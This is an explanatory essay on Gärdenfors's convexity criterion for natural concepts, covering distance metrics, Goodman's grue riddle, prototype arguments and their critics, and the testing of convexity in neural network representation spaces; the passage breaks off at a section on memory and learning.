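# The convexity criterion for natural concepts, tested in the representation spaces of neural networks

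## Concepts as regions in a space of similarity

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that the concepts people find natural, such as RED or APPLE, are convex regions of a space whose dimensions are perceivable qualities. This means that anything lying between two members of a concept is also a member. Researchers have since applied this idea, the convexity criterion, to artificial neural networks, which also represent each input as a point in a space.

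Colour is the standard example. We can represent each paint sample as a point in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity, so crimson is near scarlet and both are far from turquoise. The samples that a person would call red occupy one region of this space, and on Gärdenfors's account that region is the concept RED. Because the concept is a region rather than a set of samples, it also covers shades that nobody has mixed yet.

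Colour scientists use such spaces. *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* (Douven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, CIELAB, a three-dimensional space meant to capture how similar shades look to people. Its points differ in luminosity, saturation and hue. Comparable spaces exist for tastes, sounds, shapes and faces.

### Quality dimensions and domains

Hue, brightness, temperature and weight are quality dimensions, or respects in which two things can resemble each other or differ. Some dimensions are inseparable. A patch of colour cannot have a hue without also having some brightness, and a tone with a pitch always has a loudness. Gärdenfors calls a set of such inseparable dimensions a domain. The concepts RED and SWEET each need only one domain, while APPLE draws on several, including colour, shape and taste, and on the correlations between them (green apples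 tend to be sour).

Psychologists call bundled dimensions integral, and dimensions that people can attend to one at a time separable. The verbal test is imprecise, since every visible square has both a size and a brightness, yet these dimensions count as separable. Experiments distinguish the two types better, and *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* (Blunden, Wang and colleagues, 2015) lists four kinds. In the first, people sort things with integral dimensions by overall similarity, and things with separable dimensions by a single dimension. In the second, they learn to attend to the relevant dimension more efficiently when the dimensions are separable. In the third, they have to ignore one of two integral dimensions, and variation in it interferes unless it is correlated with the relevant dimension, in which case it helps. The fourth tests which distance formula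 fits people's judgements.

Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2025), in *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli*, ran the sorting test with red squares. They showed participants three squares at a time and asked which was the odd one out. In a typical trial, two squares had the same brightness but very different saturation, and the third was close to one of them in both brightness and saturation without matching it exactly in either. All 17 participants who saw the squares for two seconds grouped them mainly by overall similarity. When squares differ in size and brightness instead, adults who have time to look usually pair the two that match exactly on one dimension.

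### Two ways to measure distance

Suppose two patches of the same hue differ by 3 units of saturation and 4 units of brightness. The Euclidean distance between them is the length of the straight line that joins them, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The city-block distance adds up the differences, as a taxi must on a grid of streets. Two grey squares that differ by 3 units of size and 4 of brightness are 3 + 4 = 7 apart. For points x and y with coordinates x₁, x₂ and so on, the formulas are:

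- Euclidean: d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]
- City-block: d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + …

A full conceptual space needs both the Euclidean formula, which suits integral dimensions, and the city-block formula, which suits separable ones. In *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017) follow Gärdenfors in measuring Euclidean distance within each domain and adding the results across domains. They weight each dimension and each domain by how much it matters in the context. If the two patches above were the skins of two apples that also differed by 2 units of mass, the apples would be 5 + 2 = 7 apart, ignoring the weights.

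### Building a space from judgements

Treating concepts as regions in a space requires coordinates for the items, such as shades of colour, and these cannot be observed directly in a person's mind. Psychologists recover them from similarity judgements by multidimensional scaling, which is like drawing a map from a table of distances between towns. Participants rate the similarity of every pair of items in a set. A program then places the items as points in a space with a fixed number of dimensions and adjusts their positions until similar items lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart, as nearly as possible. The remaining mismatch is called "stress". Extra dimensions lower the stress by giving the points more room, so researchers usually choose the smallest number that brings it below an accepted threshold.

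Edmunds and colleagues had 24 people rate the similarity of all 28 pairs of their eight red squares on a scale from 1 to 9. The most similar pair averaged 7.68 and the least similar 2.36. A two-dimensional Euclidean map of these ratings had a stress of 0.04 per cent, compared with 3.19 per cent for a city-block map. This is the pattern for integral dimensions, although the city-block map also fits fairly well because eight points are easy to place. Six of the squares landed roughly where the standard Munsell colour chart would put them. The other two looked brighter and more saturated than they should have, possibly because of the computer screen. *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions* reports the same preference for the Euclidean formula with pitch and loudness. However, Blunden and colleagues note that a formula somewhere between the two best fits many supposedly integral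 dimensions, and that integrality may be a matter of degree.

Scholz (2025) points out in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* that the axes of such a map have no names at first. Someone has to interpret them, for example by noticing that one direction runs from dull to vivid. The map also need not match the physical order of the stimuli. In 1954 the psychologist Gösta Ekman published a classic set of colour ratings. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, 31 people rated every pair of 14 colours with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres. Wavelength orders these colours along a line from violet to red, but multidimensional scaling places them around most of a ring, the colour wheel, so that violet and red curve towards each other.

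Rating every pair soon becomes tedious, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A more serious problem is that the map depends on what people have in mind when they judge. *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* reports that when observers judged colours without an explicit representation to guide them, the colours clumped into categories with no natural order. Jones and Goldstone (2012) raise a related doubt about integral dimensions. Hue and saturation stand at a definite angle to each other in one model, but that angle has no psychological meaning in a rival model. If the rival model is right, a straight line drawn across both dimensions may reflect how the map was drawn more than how people represent colour.

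### From distance to similarity

Distance still has to translate into similarity. Roger Shepard, the psychologist who pioneered multidimensional scaling, proposed in 1987 that similarity falls off exponentially:

s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y))

Here c is a positive constant that sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. With c = 1, similarity is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. Each further unit of distance reduces similarity by the same fraction, so a small increase in distance lowers similarity a lot between near neighbours but very little between things that are already far apart.

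Shepard also had a theoretical reason for this curve. He assumed that the good berries fill some region of an animal's psychological space. An animal that has eaten one good berry knows that the region includes that berry, but not where the region lies, how large it is or what shape it has. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, describe how the near-exponential curve follows from these assumptions, because the further away a second berry lies, the fewer of the candidate regions containing the first also contain it. The derivation starts from regions and explains graded similarity by uncertainty about them.

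Douven and colleagues tested the link between distance and inference using mammals. Their 58 participants arranged the names of 20 mammals on a screen, placing animals closer together the more similar they thought they were. They then rated, out of 100, how strongly one animal having a property implies that another has it, for example how strongly it follows that zebras have property M4 if cats do. The average participant's rating came to 80.01·e^(−2.65x), where x is the distance between the two animals on a screen scaled to one unit by one. The rating therefore falls faster at short distances, dropping from about 61 to 47 as the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.2, but only from about 16 to 13 as it grows from 0.6 to 0.7.

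In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) found support for Shepard's rule in 605,019 judgements about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some participants rated how similar two items were, and others rated how likely an enzyme found in one item was to be present in another. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables, so people do not generalize by similarity alone. The exact shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Nosofsky (1988) reports data that fit a Gaussian curve, in which similarity depends on the square of the distance and so falls more slowly at short distances. Similarity decreases with distance on both curves, which is all that the question of convexity requires.

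### Convex regions

A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. "Between" needs a meaning here, and a distance can supply one. A point m lies between x and y if a detour through m adds nothing to the journey:

d(x, m) + d(m, y) = d(x, y)

A point m lies between x and y if the distances from x to m and from m to y add up to the distance from x to y. If x is at (0, 0), y at (3, 4) and m at (3, 0), the first two distances are 3 and 4 under both the city-block and Euclidean metrics. The city-block distance from x to y is 7, so m lies between them, but the Euclidean distance is 5, so it does not. As Bechberger and Kühnberger explain, the points between x and y form a straight segment under the Euclidean metric and the whole axis-aligned box with x and y at opposite corners under the city-block metric. A round disc is therefore convex under the Euclidean metric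 but not under the city-block metric.

Mathematicians normally use the straight segment between x and y, whose points have the form tx + (1 − t)y for some number t from 0 to 1. The formula gives x at t = 1, y at t = 0, and the midpoint at t = ½. For the points above, the midpoint is (1.5, 2). A set C is convex if tx + (1 − t)y belongs to C for every x and y in C and every such t. Convexity is harder to define in spaces that curve back on themselves. For example, two opposite hues on a colour circle have two equally short arcs between them. The philosopher Thomas Mormann begins with that circle in arguing that convexity is ill-defined for many colour spaces.

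The overlap of two convex regions is also convex. If two points belong to both regions, every point between them lies in the first region because that region is convex, and in the second for the same reason. So if RED and DARK are convex, their overlap, DARK RED, is convex too.

A union of convex regions need not be convex. The straight line from a vivid red to a vivid green passes through dull, greyish colours that are neither red nor green, so RED OR GREEN is not convex. A union can fail to be convex even when the regions overlap. A plus sign is the union of two crossing bars, both convex, but the line from its right tip to its top tip leaves the figure. The plus sign is still star-shaped, a weaker property which means that the straight line from its centre to any other point in the figure stays inside. Any union of convex regions that all share a point is star-shaped.

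Joining two convex concepts with "and" gives another convex concept, but joining them with "or" may not, so the convexity criterion can exclude concepts that ordinary logic allows. Gärdenfors hoped it would exclude artificial predicates such as "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined as green if examined before a certain time and otherwise blue.

### The space inside a neural network

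In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) argued that neural networks largely lack a higher-level theory of representation, and he offered conceptual spaces to provide one.

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, typically applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final outputs. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are that input's activation vector at that layer. The vector often has 768 numbers, which specify a point in a 768-dimensional space, just as three numbers specify a point in a room. This space is called the layer's representation space, or embedding space. Ten thousand photographs give ten thousand points in it.

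The last step in a typical image classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the final activations. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. If z_k is the score for class k, its probability is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for apple, pear and plum become roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The class with the highest score always has the highest probability.

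Researchers use the same kind of weighted sum to inspect earlier layers. They freeze a trained network, collect activation vectors from a middle layer, and train a small separate classifier, called a linear probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the picture shows an animal. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer, but not that the network uses it.

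Most large models learn in stages. In pretraining, the model learns a general task, such as predicting the next word or filling in a hidden part of a picture, from a vast amount of text or images. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as labelled photographs of birds. Fine-tuning moves the points, so the region a concept occupies can change shape.

A representation space resembles a conceptual space in that nearness tends to reflect similarity. Two photographs of tabby cats, for example, are usually closer together than a photograph of a tabby and one of a truck. What counts as similar depends on the training and need not match human judgement, though for colour the match can be good. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues,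 2023) compared similarities among 93 colours and found that GPT-4's aligned well with people's, using a method that does not presuppose which colour corresponds to which. But the comparison used the model's ratings, and a model can give human-like ratings without a human-like arrangement of its activations.

A network's representation space differs from a conceptual space in more than its number of dimensions. Its axes are not labelled with qualities such as hue, and usually nobody can name what a given coordinate represents. Where the next layer starts with weighted sums, one could rotate all the points, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. Such a rotation changes city-block distances, so there is no obvious reason to think city-block distance is the right measure there. Straight lines stay straight when the space is rotated or stretched, but they generally do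 not survive the non-linear step to the next layer, so a concept may be convex at one layer and not at another. In addition, the point halfway between two reds is another colour, but the point halfway between the activation vectors of two photographs may be one that no photograph would produce.

With those differences in mind, one can test Gärdenfors's thesis on trained models by asking whether the concepts people find natural form convex regions in the models' representation spaces. If they do, a further question is whether this would help a model apply a concept correctly, or pursue a goal built on one, in cases unlike those it was trained on.

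## What the convexity criterion says and what it means by "natural"

Gärdenfors first stated the criterion in a 1990 paper on induction, where he wrote that a property is natural only if its region in a conceptual space is convex. Convexity is therefore a necessary condition, which rules out regions with gaps or dents, but a convex region may still fail to be a natural property.

In the book of 2000 he split the criterion in two. He used "property" for something that belongs to a single domain, such as RED or SWEET, and "concept" for something that may draw on several, such as APPLE. His criterion for properties is: "A natural property is a convex region of a domain in a conceptual space." A natural concept, under the other criterion, consists of:

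- a set of regions in a number of domains
- a salience weight for each domain
- information about how the regions in different domains correlate

For APPLE, the regions might include colours from green through yellow to red, roundish shapes, and tastes from sour to sweet. The weights depend on context, so taste counts for more when someone is making a pie, and colour when someone is painting a still life.

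Gärdenfors's 2000 criterion for concepts does not mention convexity. In 2004 he wrote that a natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space, and by 2008 he required the region in each domain to be convex. His 2014 book proposes that every content word except a noun refers to a convex region of a single domain. Nouns for kinds of object need convex regions in several domains, along with weights, correlations and information about parts.

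These versions are not equivalent. Suppose one axis runs from green to red and another from sour to sweet, and that apples get sweeter as they redden, slowly at first and then quickly. The colours of apples form an unbroken stretch of one axis and their tastes an unbroken stretch of the other, so both regions are convex, as the 2014 version requires. But in the combined space, apples lie along a curved band, which is not convex, so the 2004 version would exclude APPLE. A network's representation space has no separate domains, so researchers who look for convex regions there are testing something closer to the 2004 version.

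### Plotting grue

The convexity criterion was meant to solve Goodman's riddle about emeralds. A thing is grue if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations thus support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the second implies that emeralds not examined before the date are blue. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones, and asked why green is projectible and grue is not.

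The date in the definition of grue does not set it apart from green, because green can also be defined with a date. Let bleen mean blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with the words grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen", and would find green the contrived one. Goodman's answer was that green is entrenched, meaning that people have projected it successfully many times. Gärdenfors thought this did little more than name the problem, and proposed looking at the shapes of the regions instead.

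Täljedal's *Conceptual Space and Projectibility* sets the date at 2000 and divides a circle into six colours of 60 degrees each: orange from 0 to 60, yellow to 120, green to 180, blue to 240, violet to 300 and red to 360. Time is a second axis. GREEN is a straight band from 120 to 180 degrees through all years, so it is convex. GRUE occupies the same band until 2000 and then jumps to the blue band, from 180 to 240.

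A green thing examined in 1990 with a hue of 150 and a blue thing examined in 2002 with a hue of 230 are both grue. A thing examined in 1999 with a hue of 210 lies three quarters of the way along the line from the first to the second. It is blue and was examined before the cutoff date, so it is bleen, and GRUE is therefore not convex. GRUE is also not convex under city-block distance, because the box between the two points contains a green thing examined in 2002, which is bleen.

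Grue can be excluded without requiring convexity. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already suggested barring predicates that depend on an absolute time or place. Gärdenfors preferred convexity because it also excludes RED OR GREEN, which does not depend on a time or place.

### A space in which grue is convex

In the same 1990 paper, Gärdenfors conceded that one can easily construct a space in which grue is convex, and Täljedal draws one. In the degrees used above, its hue coordinate equals the ordinary hue before 2000 and 360 minus the ordinary hue from 2000 on. The two grue things now have coordinates of 150 and 130, and everything on the line between them is grue. GREEN runs from 120 to 180 before 2000 and from 180 to 240 afterwards, which is the same stepped shape that GRUE had in the ordinary space. Anyone who applied the convexity criterion in this new space would project grue.

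The new circle cannot be distinguished from the ordinary one by its layout. As Täljedal points out, each new colour has the same neighbours before and after 2000. Grue, for example, always lies between bleen and "yellet", which is yellow before 2000 and violet afterwards. In ordinary terms, green lies between blue and yellow before 2000, and blue lies between green and violet afterwards.

Täljedal concludes that Gärdenfors does not reject grue for being non-convex, since he falls back on the claim that only natural dimensions count. Täljedal is right that the choice of dimensions decides between the two spaces, but choosing ordinary hue and time does not exclude grue, which is a region of the space they form. Gärdenfors therefore needs a rule about regions as well.

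Täljedal also offers predicates that people project even though their graphs are not convex. The graph of "fragile" has a step if we plot whether a glass is whole or broken against the force of a blow, and so does the graph of "mortal" if we plot alive and dead against time. But these graphs show what happens to one thing, whereas a concept's region contains the points for all the things that fall under it. On a dimension of the force needed to break something, FRAGILE is the stretch from zero to some limit, which is convex. This answer also depends on choosing a suitable dimension, though, and breaking force is not a quality anyone can see.

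Täljedal suggests that grue may be projectible after all. To confirm that a glass is fragile, one has to observe it both whole and broken, and by the same reasoning one would have to observe an emerald both before and after 2000 to confirm that it is grue. This argument works only if grue stones change colour at that date. Under Goodman's definition they don't, so a green emerald examined in 1990 is already a confirmed case of grue.

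### What fixes the dimensions

Gärdenfors himself raised the worry that if people could choose their own conceptual spaces, they could make any property they liked count as natural. He replies that perception and evolution largely determine which spaces we have.

The appeal to perception is testable, and it counts against the grue space. A green emerald with a hue of 150 looks the same on the last day of 1999 and the next morning, but in the grue space it moves from 150 to 210 overnight. People asked to compare the two views would call them identical, and multidimensional scaling would place them together. Distance in the grue space does not match similarity as people judge it, so the grue space is not a human conceptual space.

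Gärdenfors draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine to explain why induction should succeed when it follows human judgements of similarity. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. On this view, natural selection has fitted our sense of similarity to the world.

But evolution explains only how we came to have our sense of similarity. It can't explain why that sense should keep working, because selection cannot favor green over grue before the critical date. If one population of birds projects GREEN to unripe berries and another projects GRUE, with the date set at next year, both have so far made the same predictions, eaten the same berries and raised the same number of chicks.

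Whether this matters depends on what we want from a solution. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that asking for a guarantee of future success takes us back to David Hume's older problem of induction, which we cannot expect to solve. On Scorzato's reading, solving Goodman's riddle requires only a general rule that identifies the hypotheses people treat as legitimate. Dimensions fixed by perception, together with convexity, could be part of such a rule.

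In a 2024 paper, Scholz reconstructs Gärdenfors's argument in three steps: our most projectible concepts are convex, convex concepts have served us best in reasoning, and they have done so because they are natural. The last step is meant to justify our inductions, not just describe them. Scholz doubts that it can if "natural" means "useful for survival", because mistaken judgments can also help us survive. Mistaking a bear for a boulder is more dangerous for a hiker than mistaking a boulder for a bear, so evolution may favour a tendency to see animals that are not there. Similarly, rejecting many edible mushrooms as poisonous may help someone live longer.

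Gärdenfors could reply that science corrects such errors, as when biologists found that dolphins are mammals despite resembling fish. Scholz observes that the justification would then come from the success of science, and naturalness would add nothing to it. In 2024 Scholz concluded that some concepts work because they capture the structure of the world, and that their success would otherwise be a miracle. By his 2025 dissertation he had grown sceptical of that argument, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation the best one. He now relies on the methods of science to keep concepts in contact with the world.

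### Three senses of "natural"

Much of this dispute depends on what "natural" means, and the word has at least three senses. A natural concept may be economical, meaning people can learn it from a few examples and remember and apply it with little effort. It may be widespread, meaning many languages have a word for it. Or it may be objective, meaning it matches a division in the world that does not depend on how anyone thinks about it. DOG is plausibly all three, which makes it easy to confuse the senses.

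Other concepts are natural in only some of these senses. ELECTRON is as objective as any concept, but hardly anyone learns it without instruction. Many languages have a word for red, yet there is no physical boundary at the wavelength where red gives way to orange. Convexity bears most directly on whether a concept is economical, and vocabulary surveys show whether it is widespread. Neither establishes that the concept is objective, and unless it is, inductions that use it can succeed only by luck.

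In *Conceptual spaces: Naturalness or cognitive sparseness?*, Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) build their case on this gap. They distinguish two problems that philosophers often treat as one. The problem of abundance is that there are far too many possible groupings of things, including cats-or-dogs and everything that is not a raven, so we need a way to select a small set to reason with. The problem of objectivity is that the selected groupings should track real properties. Convexity and its companion criteria address abundance, and Scholz and Vosgerau praise them as the first such criteria to reflect how people think. But the criteria do not address objectivity, so Scholz and Vosgerau would rename cognitive naturalness "cognitive sparseness".

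Their main example is fictional kinds such as ORC, which is easy to learn and to tell apart from WIZARD. They expect ORC to meet Gärdenfors's criteria as well as DOG does. Since orcs don't exist, a theory that counts ORC as natural cannot be describing real divisions. Nobody seems to have measured the region for ORC, but the expectation is reasonable because writers invent creatures by combining familiar qualities.

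Igor Douven, a philosopher who has developed the theory with Gärdenfors, argued in 2024 that natural concepts can depend on minds and still be objective, because we don't decide which concepts are best for creatures like us. Scholz and Vosgerau accept that we don't control this, but deny that it is enough to make the concepts objective, since visual illusions are also beyond our control and do not track the world.

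How damaging this objection is depends on what the criterion is for. By 2024 Gärdenfors was presenting it as an account of what makes concepts economical for people who reason and communicate, and he explicitly set aside theories of natural kinds as real divisions. The objection doesn't undermine that account, but it does show that the criterion isn't a complete answer to Goodman, unless such an answer only has to describe which predicates people project.

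### What convexity leaves out

Even for economical concepts, convexity is at most a necessary condition. Shades with a hue between 137 and 139 degrees form a convex region, but no language is likely to need a word for them. If the boundary of BLACK is flat, NON-BLACK is also convex, but it covers so many colours that calling something non-black conveys very little.

In 2019 Douven and Gärdenfors treated the choice of concepts as a design problem. A good system of concepts should be parsimonious, so that it does not overload memory, and informative, so that its concepts divide the space finely and fairly evenly. These aims conflict because more concepts carry more information but take more memory. Each concept should also have a prototype, or most typical point, that represents its members well and is easy to tell from other concepts' prototypes. Finally, people should be able to learn the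 system from a few examples.

Douven and Gärdenfors added that concepts should be well-formed, meaning that things under the same concept are as similar as possible and things under different concepts as dissimilar as possible. The cognitive scientist Terry Regier and colleagues had given a formula for this in 2007, in a study of colour words. For a division of a space into concepts, the score is

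W = Σ sim(x, y) for pairs within a concept + Σ [1 − sim(x, y)] for pairs in different concepts

where sim(x, y) is the similarity of x and y on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose four shades lie at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line, and similarity is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. Grouping 0 with 1 and 4 with 5 scores 4.64. Putting 0 on its own and grouping 1, 4 and 5 scores only 3.04, although both groupings cut the line into two convex pieces. The non-convex grouping of 0 with 4 and 1 with 5 scores 3.24, slightly more than the worse of the convex ones. Well-formedness can therefore choose between convex systems, and it does not always favour convexity. Four separate concepts would score 5.17, so one has to fix the number of concepts or count parsimony separately.

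In 2024 Gärdenfors added coherence, which he and the philosopher Matías Osta-Vélez measure as the share of the variance among a concept's members that lies along the direction of greatest spread, called the first principal component. If the variance is 6 in that direction and 3 and 1 in the two perpendicular directions, coherence is 6/10, or 0.6. On this account BIRD should score high, because many properties of birds vary together, and CHAIR should score low. But members that cluster tightly and evenly around one point in three dimensions score only a third, even though they are almost identical.

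Strößner, in *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*, observes that most arguments for convexity concern single domains such as colour, while the best examples of natural concepts are nouns like "apple", which involve several domains. One of the three criteria she proposes for such concepts is that they should have characteristic features, each a region in some domain that matches the concept as closely as possible. The smell of coffee is a characteristic feature because almost all coffee has it and almost nothing else does. She does not require these regions to be convex.

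A natural concept should also stay within the parts of the space where things actually occur. If two regions contain the same things and one lies inside the other, the smaller is better. This can conflict with convexity. Age and height are separable dimensions, so the right measure for them is arguably city-block distance, under which only boxes are convex. A box that holds all children from newborns to tall teenagers also includes a one-year-old who is 1.50 metres tall. Bechberger and Kühnberger would give up convexity here to represent the correlation between age and height. Strößner prefers narrower concepts such as INFANT, whose boxes contain little empty space. But CHILD is an ordinary word that people learn early, and its box still contains the same empty space.

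Strößner's remaining criterion concerns the density f(x), which is how common things are at each point x. For every level t above zero, the points of the concept where f(x) is at least t should form a convex region. In one dimension, the density must therefore have a single peak, and people do find categories with two separate peaks very hard to learn. In two dimensions, the density is like a hill on which every contour line encloses a convex area. Boundaries between concepts then run through the valleys, which gives a definite meaning to the old idea of carving nature at its joints.

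This criterion implies that the part of a concept where instances occur is convex. As t falls towards zero, the contours widen, each enclosing the last, and a union of convex regions nested in this way is always convex. But the criterion may be too strict, because DOG fails it if dachshunds and Great Danes form separate peaks.

Strößner's criteria also bear on the problem of orcs. A rule that natural concepts cover only inhabited regions excludes ORC, because no orcs exist. The rule brings some information about the world into the theory, but it does not settle which dimensions to use, because one can also measure how common things are at each point of the grue space.

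### Convexity for measurements only

Scholz and Vosgerau propose that action provides the missing link to the world. By acting, we learn that a long rod won't go sideways through a narrow doorway, and that people eat spaghetti with a fork and spoon. The fact about the rod depends far less on us than the one about spaghetti, and scientists design their measurements to isolate regularities like the one about the rod.

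Scorzato also turns to measurement, but keeps a role for convexity. He requires it only of quantities that scientists measure directly, and only in the small region of uncertainty around each reading. For example, a single thermometer reading can be "20 degrees, give or take one" but not "either 20 or 30 degrees, give or take one", although a calculation might give such a result.

Suppose someone measures the colour of an emerald very close to the critical date, with a slightly inaccurate clock. On axes of colour and time, the uncertainty forms one small box. On axes of grue-bleen colour and time, the box splits in two, because a green stone is grue if the clock is fast and bleen if it is slow. Even long after the date, nobody can tell which emeralds in a bag of green ones are grue without a record of when someone first examined each stone.

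Scorzato argues that a device built to detect grue directly would either have to report a larger region of uncertainty, and so be less accurate, or respond to a new physical quantity that we would have to add to the theory. Goodman showed that we are free to choose which words to treat as basic, but we have much less freedom over what our instruments respond to, so grue and green are no longer symmetrical.

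Scorzato does not treat convexity alone as a test of good theories. He thinks it would be too strong, because physics relies on concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark. It would also be too weak, because a crude rule with a long list of exceptions can use only convex properties. He therefore combines convexity with simplicity. Of two equally accurate theories, scientists should prefer the one with the shorter list of assumptions, counting every quantity that the theory takes as directly measured. The grue theory needs an extra quantity to be equally accurate, so scientists should prefer its rival.

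Scorzato's proposal ties the choice of dimensions to facts about instruments, which neither evolution nor human judgements of similarity could do. But it gives up most of Gärdenfors's thesis, because it requires only a convex region around one reading of one stone's colour and leaves open whether GREEN as a whole is convex.

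## Why natural concepts should be convex: the arguments and their critics

A concept can be a region without being a convex one, so the convexity thesis needs separate support. Gärdenfors has argued that convexity follows from the way people sort things by prototypes, that it saves memory and speeds up learning, and that it helps people understand one another. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2017), Hernández-Conde denied that any of these arguments compels us to accept convexity. Gärdenfors summed up his answer in the titles of his reply, which he drafted as *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* and published in 2019 as *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*.

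### Sorting by the nearest prototype

People regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin seems a more typical bird than an eagle, and an eagle more typical than a chicken. Prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, explains these judgements by how close each member is to the category's prototype. If each thing falls under the concept whose prototype is nearest, the space splits into cells, one around each prototype. Mathematicians call this a Voronoi partition, and if distance is Euclidean, every cell is convex.

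To prove it, take two prototypes p and q. A point x is at least as near to p as to q when

|x − p|² ≤ |x − q|²

Multiplying out gives a term |x|² on both sides. Cancelling it leaves

2x·(q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|²

The left side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and the right side is a fixed number. If two points satisfy this inequality, so does every point on the straight line between them, because its weighted sum lies between theirs. The points nearer to p than to q therefore fill one side of a flat boundary. The cell of p is the overlap of such half-spaces, one for each other prototype, and an overlap of convex regions is convex. For prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 1), a point (a, b) belongs to the first concept when 4a + 2b ≤ 5. An image classifier that picks the highest of several weighted sums also divides its final space into regions with flat boundaries.

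The terms that cancelled no longer do so with city-block distance. With the same two prototypes, the point (1.4, 0) is 1.4 from the first and 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 from the second. The point (0.4, 5) is 5.4 from the first and 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 from the second. Both points belong to the first concept, but their midpoint, (0.9, 2.5), is 3.4 from the first prototype and only 2.6 from the second, so the concept is not convex. The boundary runs straight up at a = 1.5 as far as (1.5, 0), slants across to (0.5, 1), and runs straight up again from there. The concept is still not convex under the city-block meaning of "between", because the midpoint also lies in the box between the two points.

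Gärdenfors had noted this exception in 2000, and he rests the prototype argument on single domains, where Euclidean distance fits best. But the best fit is rarely exact. Both distances are cases of one formula,

d(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|^p + |x₂ − y₂|^p + …)^(1/p)

with the exponent p equal to 1 for city-block and 2 for Euclidean distance. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment from 1972 in which an exponent of 1.7 fitted integral dimensions best. At that value, (1.2, 0) and (0, 3) both belong to the first concept, while their midpoint, (0.6, 1.5), is nearer the second prototype (1.54 against 1.68). The boundary bends less than the city-block one, though, and as the exponent approaches 2 the dents become too shallow to find in people's judgements.

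Hernández-Conde also suspects that this reasoning is circular. Gärdenfors treats a good Euclidean fit as a mark of integral dimensions, so he cannot cite integrality as evidence that the distance is Euclidean. Gärdenfors answers that the fit is one criterion among several. This is a good answer if researchers first identify integral dimensions in some other way, such as the sorting task with red squares, and then compare the distance formulas.

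### When some prototypes count for more

Even Euclidean distance does not guarantee convexity if prototypes carry different weights. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs and hardly any foxes may be more likely to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. Hernández-Conde suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by a factor such as 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples the person has met. The factor is 2 after one fox and close to 1 after hundreds of dogs.

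Put the prototype of DOG at (0, 0) and that of FOX at (3, 0), and double all distances to the second. The boundary consists of the points (a, b) for which

a² + b² = 4[(a − 3)² + b²]

which simplifies to (a − 4)² + b² = 4. FOX is therefore a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0), and DOG is everything outside it. DOG contains (1, 0), where the distances to compare are 1 and 4, and (7, 0), where they are 7 and 8. It does not contain (4, 0), where they are 4 and 2.

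Under this rule, an animal that differs from the typical dog in a foxlike direction counts as a fox at first, but counts as a dog again if it differs far enough in the same direction. Gärdenfors says he knows of no psychological data that support such a rule. His theory does include weights on dimensions, but these keep concepts convex as long as they are the same for every prototype, because they only stretch the axes.

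### What prototypes do support

Hernández-Conde's main claim about prototypes is that they support only star-shaped regions. Suppose that o belongs to the concept with prototype p, and let q be any rival prototype. If a lies between o and p, then

d(a, p) = d(o, p) − d(o, a) ≤ d(o, q) − d(o, a) ≤ d(a, q)

The first step follows from the definition of "between", and the second holds because o is at least as near to p as to q. The third follows from the triangle inequality. So a also belongs to the concept. The argument works for both city-block and Euclidean distance. It fails for weighted prototypes, since the line from the prototype of DOG to (7, 0) passes through FOX, so DOG is not even star-shaped.

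Members of a star-shaped region can also be more or less typical depending on their distance from the centre, so differences in typicality are not evidence that a concept is convex. Gärdenfors accepts this and proposes convexity as an additional hypothesis, which makes his theory more informative than prototype theory and easier to refute.

He also denies that convex concepts must come from prototypes. LONG and HEAVY have no most typical point, yet each covers an unbroken stretch of its dimension. Some convex divisions could not come from any set of prototypes. One example is a line cut at 1, 2, 10 and 11. Each cut would have to lie midway between the prototypes on either side of it. The prototype for the stretch from 1 to 2 is within one unit of the cut at 2, so the next prototype must be below 3. That puts it more than 7 units from the cut at 10, so the prototype after it would have to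 lie beyond 17, outside its own stretch from 10 to 11.

### Memory and learning

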